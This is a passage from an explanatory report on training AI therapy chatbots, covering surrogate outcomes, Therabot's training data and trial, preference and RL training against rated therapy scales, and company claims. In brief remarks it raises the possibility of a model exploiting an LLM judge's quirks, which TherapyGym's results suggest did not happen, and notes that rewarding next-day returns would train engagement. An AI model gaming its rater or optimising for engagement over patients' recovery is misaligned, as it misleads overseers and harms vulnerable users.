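The index also reduced the standard error by 35 percent, because it leaves out the part of the later outcome that early measures can't predict. If the method's assumptions hold, that part is only noise in the comparison. If early measures at the example clinic explained 40 percent of the variance in final scores, a trial of a technique that improves those scores by 0.2 standard deviations would need about 160 patients per group with the index, compared with 390 using final scores.

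A surrogate index can also be better than the raw early measures for choosing a policy. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of deciding which customers to target. A policy that directly maximized revenue in the first six months did not detectably improve on existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues report that a policy learned from a surrogate index did about as well as one learned from the true long-term outcomes.

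### What the index assumes

The method depends on three assumptions. The first is that the comparison in the newer records is fair, for example because the clinic assigned patients at random. The second, called surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the final outcome only through the early measures. Among patients with the same early measures and starting condition, the final outcome must be unrelated to which treatment they received. The third, comparability, is that the early measures predict the outcome equally well in both sets of records. Comparability can fail when results have gone out of date, so the index does not solve that problem of delay.

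Early measures are hard to defend as surrogates for the outcome of a whole course of therapy. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* notes that earlier work mostly used surrogates to study short treatments, such as job training. A therapist or an AI system keeps treating the patient after the early measurement. If two policies differ mainly in sessions five to twelve, measures from session four can't show that difference. Early measures are better suited to comparing ways of starting treatment.

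Hidden differences between patients can also bias an index. Hopeful patients may both rate their therapist highly and recover more often, even if the rating itself has no effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an index then overestimates the long-term benefit, even when the early measures carry the whole effect of the treatment. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to such hidden confounding, under further assumptions.

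Many of the experts at the workshop doubted that the assumptions held on their own platforms. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, methods that relied on observational data often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign. The experts preferred to learn the link between early and late results from past experiments, but few companies have run enough long experiments to do this, and a clinic has probably run none.

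### A better surrogate and a worse outcome

Suppose a developer's only early measure is patients' rating of the alliance. In the archive, outcomes are 0.28 higher when this rating is one standard deviation higher. Half of this difference is a real effect of the relationship, and the other half arises because hopeful patients give high ratings. The developer tests a policy that always reassures patients who skip an exercise. Patients like it, and ratings rise by 0.5 standard deviations, so the index predicts a benefit of 0.14.

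But the share of patients who do their exercises falls from 60 to 40 percent, and doing them improves the outcome by 0.8 standard deviations. The better relationship adds 0.07 standard deviations and the missed exercises subtract 0.16, so the true effect is −0.09. If one standard deviation equals 6 points on the PHQ-9, the developer expects patients to score 0.8 points better, but they score about half a point worse. Researchers call this reversal the surrogate paradox, and a larger trial would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

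Adding a second early measure helps. If the index also included whether patients did their exercises, and exercise was unrelated to the ratings in the archive, the index would predict 0.14 − 0.16, or −0.02, which is still too favorable but has the right sign. Athey and colleagues give a similar example with online advertisements. Clicks predict purchases if the archive contains informative advertisements, but clickbait raises clicks without raising interest in the product. Also measuring time spent on the seller's website would reduce the error.

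The example clinic could test for some of these failures before training anything, because its archive contains both early and final scores. It would predict each patient's final score from the measures at session four, then check whether therapists still differ in how far their patients end up above or below the prediction. Patients at this clinic come to therapists at random, so if surrogacy held, no therapist effect would remain. With 4,000 patients, the clinic would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a remaining effect of 1 percent. The English data, in which therapists' results diverge as treatment goes on, suggest it would find one.

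## What happened when AI systems were trained on therapists' work?

The first models trained to imitate recorded conversations made poor therapists. Training on dialogues that experts wrote for the purpose worked better, at least in one team's own assessment, and symptoms fell more among people who used the resulting chatbot, Therabot, than among people on a waiting list. Other developers have raised their models' scores on a scale for rating therapists, in one case above those of human therapists, but such ratings are weak evidence that patients will recover.

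### Therabot's three datasets

Researchers at Dartmouth College began building Therabot in 2019. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the project, described its history in a 2025 interview with the podcast Depresh Mode. The team first trained a model on internet forums where people with mental health problems support one another. They chose these forums because earlier research had found better mental health among cancer survivors with access to similar ones. When a user wrote that he was depressed and asked what to do, the model replied in the first person that it lacked the energy to get out of bed and wanted life to be over.

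Accurate imitation would produce this result, because people who answer a depressed person on a forum are often depressed themselves. A model that predicts the next post well will therefore often write as a depressed person would.

The team then trained a new model on videos that teach psychotherapists how to do therapy, of which there are thousands. This model answered the same question with "mm-hm" or "go on". Within three to five exchanges, it usually told users that their problems came from their relationship with their mother, though nobody had mentioned her. The researchers called both models "dramatic failures", according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article.

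Some accounts, including MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety*, describe the second dataset as transcripts of therapy sessions. If the dataset came from teaching videos, as Jacobson said, the therapists were probably better than average, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain the failure. The model more likely failed because cloning copies whatever is common, and "mm-hm" is one of the most common things a therapist says. Therapists say it with a nod and an attentive look, which a transcript omits. A remark about a patient's mother may also be reasonable after an hour of hearing about her, but the model copied the remark without the evidence that had prompted it.

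For the third dataset, the team wrote conversations instead of collecting them. Experts invented patients and wrote the replies they would want Therabot to give, using methods that had worked in randomized trials. A second expert reviewed each dialogue before it entered the training data. Jacobson estimated that the effort took more than 100,000 hours of work by over 100 people. A clinic with 100 therapists who each see patients for 20 hours a week could record that many hours of sessions in a year, which helps explain why companies are interested in archives.

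The team judged about 1 in 10 replies from the model trained on videos to be both personalized and acceptable. About six months before ChatGPT's launch, the figure for Therabot had reached 9 in 10. Language models in general also improved quickly in those years, and Jacobson did not say in the interview how much of the gain came from the new dialogues.

Having experts write new dialogues removes the need to tell good therapists from poor ones in an archive, but the problem of shared habits remains because the experts probably have many of the same habits as the therapists in the archive.

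### The Therabot trial

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults through online advertisements. All had symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly gave 106 access to the chatbot, Therabot, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app sent its users daily prompts to use it for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four weeks without prompts.

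After four weeks, PHQ-9 scores for depression had fallen by 6.13 points among people using Therabot and by 2.63 points among those on the waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). The difference of 3.5 points is about 0.6 standard deviations on the scale used for the example clinic. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved significantly more with Therabot, and the advantage remained after eight weeks.

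Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average reductions among Therabot users of 51 percent in depressive symptoms, 31 percent in anxiety and 19 percent in concerns related to eating disorders. These reductions are not measured relative to the control group, who were on a waiting list. After four weeks, that group's depression had improved 43 percent as much as that of Therabot users.

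Participants also rated their working alliance with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a human therapist. On average, participants used Therabot for about six hours and sent 260 messages.

The trial is good evidence that access to Therabot helped, but it can't show that the expert-written dialogues were the reason, because the two groups differed in many other ways. Therabot's users could write to it at any hour, received daily reminders, and knew that they were getting a new treatment. The chatbot was also under close human supervision. Staff read nearly every message soon after it was sent, stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, 13 times.

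Comparing a therapy chatbot only with no treatment could be misleading, because a general chatbot may help almost as much. In the pilot trial reported in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment to use a chatbot designed for solution-focused therapy, talk to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, or receive nothing. Compared with the group that received nothing, depression scores on the PHQ-9 after three weeks had improved by 0.47 standard deviations more in the therapy chatbot group and 0.44 more in the ChatGPT group.

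If Kuta and colleagues had left out the ChatGPT group, readers might have credited the whole benefit to the therapy chatbot's special design. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference between the chatbots, and fewer people completed all their sessions with the therapy chatbot (39 percent, compared with 62 percent for ChatGPT). Its developers had also used prompts and software around an existing model instead of training on therapists' dialogues. So the result shows only that a comparison with a waiting list can't establish whether Therabot's dialogues mattered, not that they were useless.

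The trial also did not compare Therabot with human therapists. MIT Technology Review, quoted in Slashdot's *First Trial of Generative AI Therapy Shows It Might Help With Depression*, reported that the results were similar to those in trials of psychotherapy with 16 hours of human treatment. That comparison is loose because different trials enroll different patients. Jacobson said he next wanted a trial comparing Therabot with human providers. In July 2026, Therabot was in beta testing, and several more trials were finishing or about to start.

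### Imitating transcripts, real and synthetic

An earlier paper, *An Evaluation of Generative Pre-Training Model-based Therapy Chatbot for Caregivers* (Wang, Mujib and colleagues, 2021), started with 306 transcripts of real therapy sessions with people caring for a relative with dementia. The therapists used problem-solving therapy, a treatment for depression and anxiety. After removing duplicates and sessions outside the main treatment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on 179 sessions. They used another 60 to compare its replies with the therapists' own.

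Fine-tuning GPT-2 brought its replies closer in length to the therapists', but it also produced more replies with no words, such as a row of question marks. With or without fine-tuning, the model's replies were more often negative and less often positive than the therapists'. GPT-2 was so much weaker than current models that these faults are probably a poor guide to what a model could learn from the same transcripts today. The measures were also too crude to distinguish good therapy from bad, since a harmful reply can have the right length and a positive tone.

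Tahir (2025), in *The Thinking Therapist*, compared two ways of training on the same set of conversations in acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which aims to change how people relate to difficult thoughts instead of removing them. A large language model wrote 100 conversations between invented patients and a therapist. Tahir scored them for empathy and fidelity to ACT and kept the best 50, which contained 1,250 therapist replies.

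He then trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, using either supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary behavior cloning, or ORPO, a form of preference training that raises the odds of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one. For each method, he trained one version that writes out its reasoning before replying and one that does not. Each version then held 150 conversations with simulated patients, and another language model scored them on the same two scales.

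| Training | ACT fidelity | ACT fidelity with written reasoning | Empathy | Empathy with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 26.9 | 5.45 | 5.29 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.1 | 24.8 | 4.72 | 5.07 |
| Preference training | 29.5 | 29.6 | 5.76 | 5.68 |

Cloning the best half of the conversations left the model with lower scores than it had before any training, even though Tahir had selected them on the same scales he later used for testing. He suggests that the cloned model learned the surface content of a small set of examples, while the preference-trained model learned a manner of responding. With only 1,250 examples, the cloned model probably overfit. But Tahir does not explain where the rejected replies used in preference training came from. If they were obviously bad, they gave the preference-trained model extra information about what to avoid, so the two models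 differed in their data as well as their training method.

A language model rated these conversations with simulated patients, so the study provides no evidence about recovery. It does show that training a capable model to imitate selected good examples can make it worse.

### Rewarding a model for its ratings

A developer can also use the rating itself as the reward. Tahir considered this but gave up after repeated training failures. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) succeeded with a slightly larger model, Qwen3-4B.

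They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, on which experts score a therapist from 0 to 6 for each of 11 skills, such as setting an agenda, pacing the session and assigning homework. Two licensed practitioners rated a set of 116 conversations between simulated patients and various language models. The researchers dropped two skills on which the practitioners agreed poorly. They then had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, act as judge and score each new conversation. The reward was

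Σᵢ wᵢ · (scoreᵢ / 6) − Σⱼ λⱼ · violationⱼ

The first sum covers the nine remaining skills, weighted by w. The second subtracts a penalty λ for each of four safety violations: giving advice about medication, or failing to address a crisis, abuse, or serious difficulty in daily functioning. Suppose the weights are equal and add up to 1, and each penalty is 0.25. A conversation that scores 3 on every skill and contains one violation then gets a total of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

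The simulated patients came from 106 profiles, each describing a person's history, beliefs and ways of coping. The researchers used a program to expand these to 13,093 profiles, and a small language model played the patients. The patient and therapist each spoke five times per conversation. The model being trained treated every patient four times. The algorithm, GRPO, then made replies more probable if they came from conversations that scored above the average of the four, and less probable if they came from conversations that scored below it.

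Unlike a clinic, this procedure always compares treatments of the same simulated patient, so case mix can't distort the comparison, and it produces a score within seconds or minutes. The scores are still noisy. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.56 with the practitioners' scores, about the same as the practitioners' correlation with each other (0.58).

Clinicians who did not know which model they were rating gave the original model an average of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the trained model 0.60. Before rescaling, these averages were 0.6 and 3.6 out of 6, where 3 means satisfactory. The judge's scores rose by a similar amount, from 0.16 to 0.59, so the model had not simply learned to exploit the judge's quirks. The rate of safety violations that clinicians found, averaged over the four types, also fell from 0.38 to 0.20.

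When Huang and colleagues repeated the training without the safety penalty, the violation rate by the judge's count was 0.43, compared with 0.13 with the penalty and 0.38 before any training. They suggest that this training raised the model's skill scores at the expense of safety. The penalty clearly helped, but there is only weak evidence that training without it made the model less safe than before. The rates for individual violations are all multiples of 0.1, which suggests that each model was judged on about ten conversations. If so, the rise from 0.38 to 0.43 is two more violations in 40 checks.

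The starting point also makes the improvement look more impressive than it is. The researchers gave several larger models only a two-sentence instruction to act as a cognitive behavioral therapist. The same judge gave o3-mini an average score of 0.65 across all 11 skills and Gemini 2.0 Flash an average of 0.78. A model can earn good ratings without special training on therapy.

No real patients took part in the study. Competence ratings are at best weakly related to patients' outcomes, so a sixfold rise in the rating could come with a large benefit, a small one or none.

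### Limbic's ratings and recovery rates

The company Limbic has published ratings and patient outcomes for its own system. Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) tested the Limbic Layer, software that adds clinical reasoning to an existing language model, in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*. The figures below come from the company's summary of the study, which contains no information on what data Limbic used to build the layer.

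In the randomized part, 227 people each had a session with a language model alone, the same model with the layer, or a licensed cognitive behavioral therapist. A panel of 22 clinicians then rated anonymous transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. Models with the layer scored 43 percent higher on average than models without it, and also higher than the human therapists. The participants' own ratings of the sessions, however, did not differ significantly between the human therapists and the AI.

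According to *AI Outperformed Therapists*, an article by the care provider Emora Health, the comparison included only six therapists, who worked entirely by text. The average of six randomly chosen therapists will typically miss the average of all therapists by about 0.4 of the standard deviation between therapists. Working by text also kept the therapists from using their voices and faces, but didn't limit the language model. The result is reasonable evidence that the layer improves a model's ratings, but weaker evidence that the model is a better therapist than people are.

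The outcome data come from a different group of people, outside the randomized comparison. Limbic analyzed 19,674 conversations with 8,920 users of its app, some of whom were also seeing a human therapist in the English health service. The layer does little during open conversation and more during structured therapeutic sessions, so users differ in their exposure to it. Over about ten weeks, 52 percent of users with the highest exposure recovered, compared with 33 percent of those with lower exposure.

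Greater exposure may have helped, but a user's exposure depends largely on what they choose to do in the app. Suppose that 60 percent of motivated users and 25 percent of other users recover, whatever the app does. If 77 percent of the high-exposure group and 23 percent of the low-exposure group are motivated, the recovery rates will be 52 and 33 percent, as Limbic found. To separate the effect of exposure from that of motivation, Limbic would have to vary the layer's activity at random among users who do the same kinds of sessions.

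### What companies with session archives train on

SonderMind, a mental health company with its own network of therapists, has data from millions of sessions, according to Reed and Clarke (2026), who write on the company's behalf in *Toward Clinically Grounded LLMs*. Software removes identifying details and then reduces each session to what they call its therapeutic dynamics, meaning the structure of the exchange, the techniques the therapist used and the general form of each intervention. The company fine-tunes a language model on the result, not on the transcripts themselves.

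This may solve the problem that ruined Therabot's second model, since a summary of techniques leaves out filler like "mm-hm". It may also discard the details that made an intervention right for a particular patient. Reed and Clarke acknowledge that removing too much would leave nothing to learn.

SonderMind evaluates the model by having another language model judge its conversations with simulated users. Reed and Clarke report that fine-tuning made the model more like human clinicians in pacing, guided discovery and interpersonal effectiveness, and less likely to agree with everything a user said. They give no figures, and the resemblance to clinicians doesn't show that the model is better than average, because a perfect copy of average practice would also resemble them.

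Their article doesn't mention selecting sessions or therapists by patients' outcomes. It describes the data as coming from clinicians who help people get better, which is no doubt true of the network as a whole but doesn't distinguish the better therapists from the rest.

The launch announcements from Talkspace and Slingshot AI, described earlier, leave the same question open. Slingshot comes closest to training on outcomes, because it says the last phase of training for its chatbot Ash uses signals from conversations with users. Those signals could be anything from a user returning the next day to a lasting drop in symptoms. Training on next-day returns would mostly reward the model for being engaging.

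### Which methods remain untested

The next table sorts the systems by how their developers used therapists' work, and by how they tested the result.

| Method | Tested with ratings or measures of language | Tested on patients' symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the records without selecting by quality | Therabot's first two models, the GPT-2 model, SonderMind's model | None |
| Imitate examples that experts wrote or selected | Tahir's supervised model | Therabot |
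| Reward ratings or preferences | TherapyGym's model, Tahir's preference-trained model | None |
| Select or reward by patients' outcomes | None | None |

SonderMind is in the first row because of what its engineers have published, but the company may select sessions in ways they did not mention. Ash combines several methods, possibly including the one in the last row. Hull and colleagues tracked its users' depression scores, but we can't tell from those scores which phase of training caused any improvement. Limbic's layer is not in the table because its summary doesn't describe the training data. None of these developers reports inferring therapists' skill from their behavior.

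None of these systems tested outcome filtering, outcome weighting or learned values in therapy, so the last row is empty and the gains calculated for the example clinic remain predictions. The other rows can't be ranked against each other because their systems differ in base model, kind of therapy, patients and measures.

A trial of the chatbot Woebot shows how researchers could isolate the effect of a single component. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* reports that 160 people each used one of two versions of the chatbot for two weeks. One version followed fixed rules and the other included generative AI, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had which.

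Nobody seems to have run such a trial to compare training data. Researchers would need to train two copies of the same base model, one on every therapist's sessions in an archive and the other on only the sessions of the therapists with the best average outcomes. They would then randomly assign patients to the two models and compare the patients' symptoms. Adding a third copy trained on expert-written dialogues would test whether Therabot's expensive approach does better than either.
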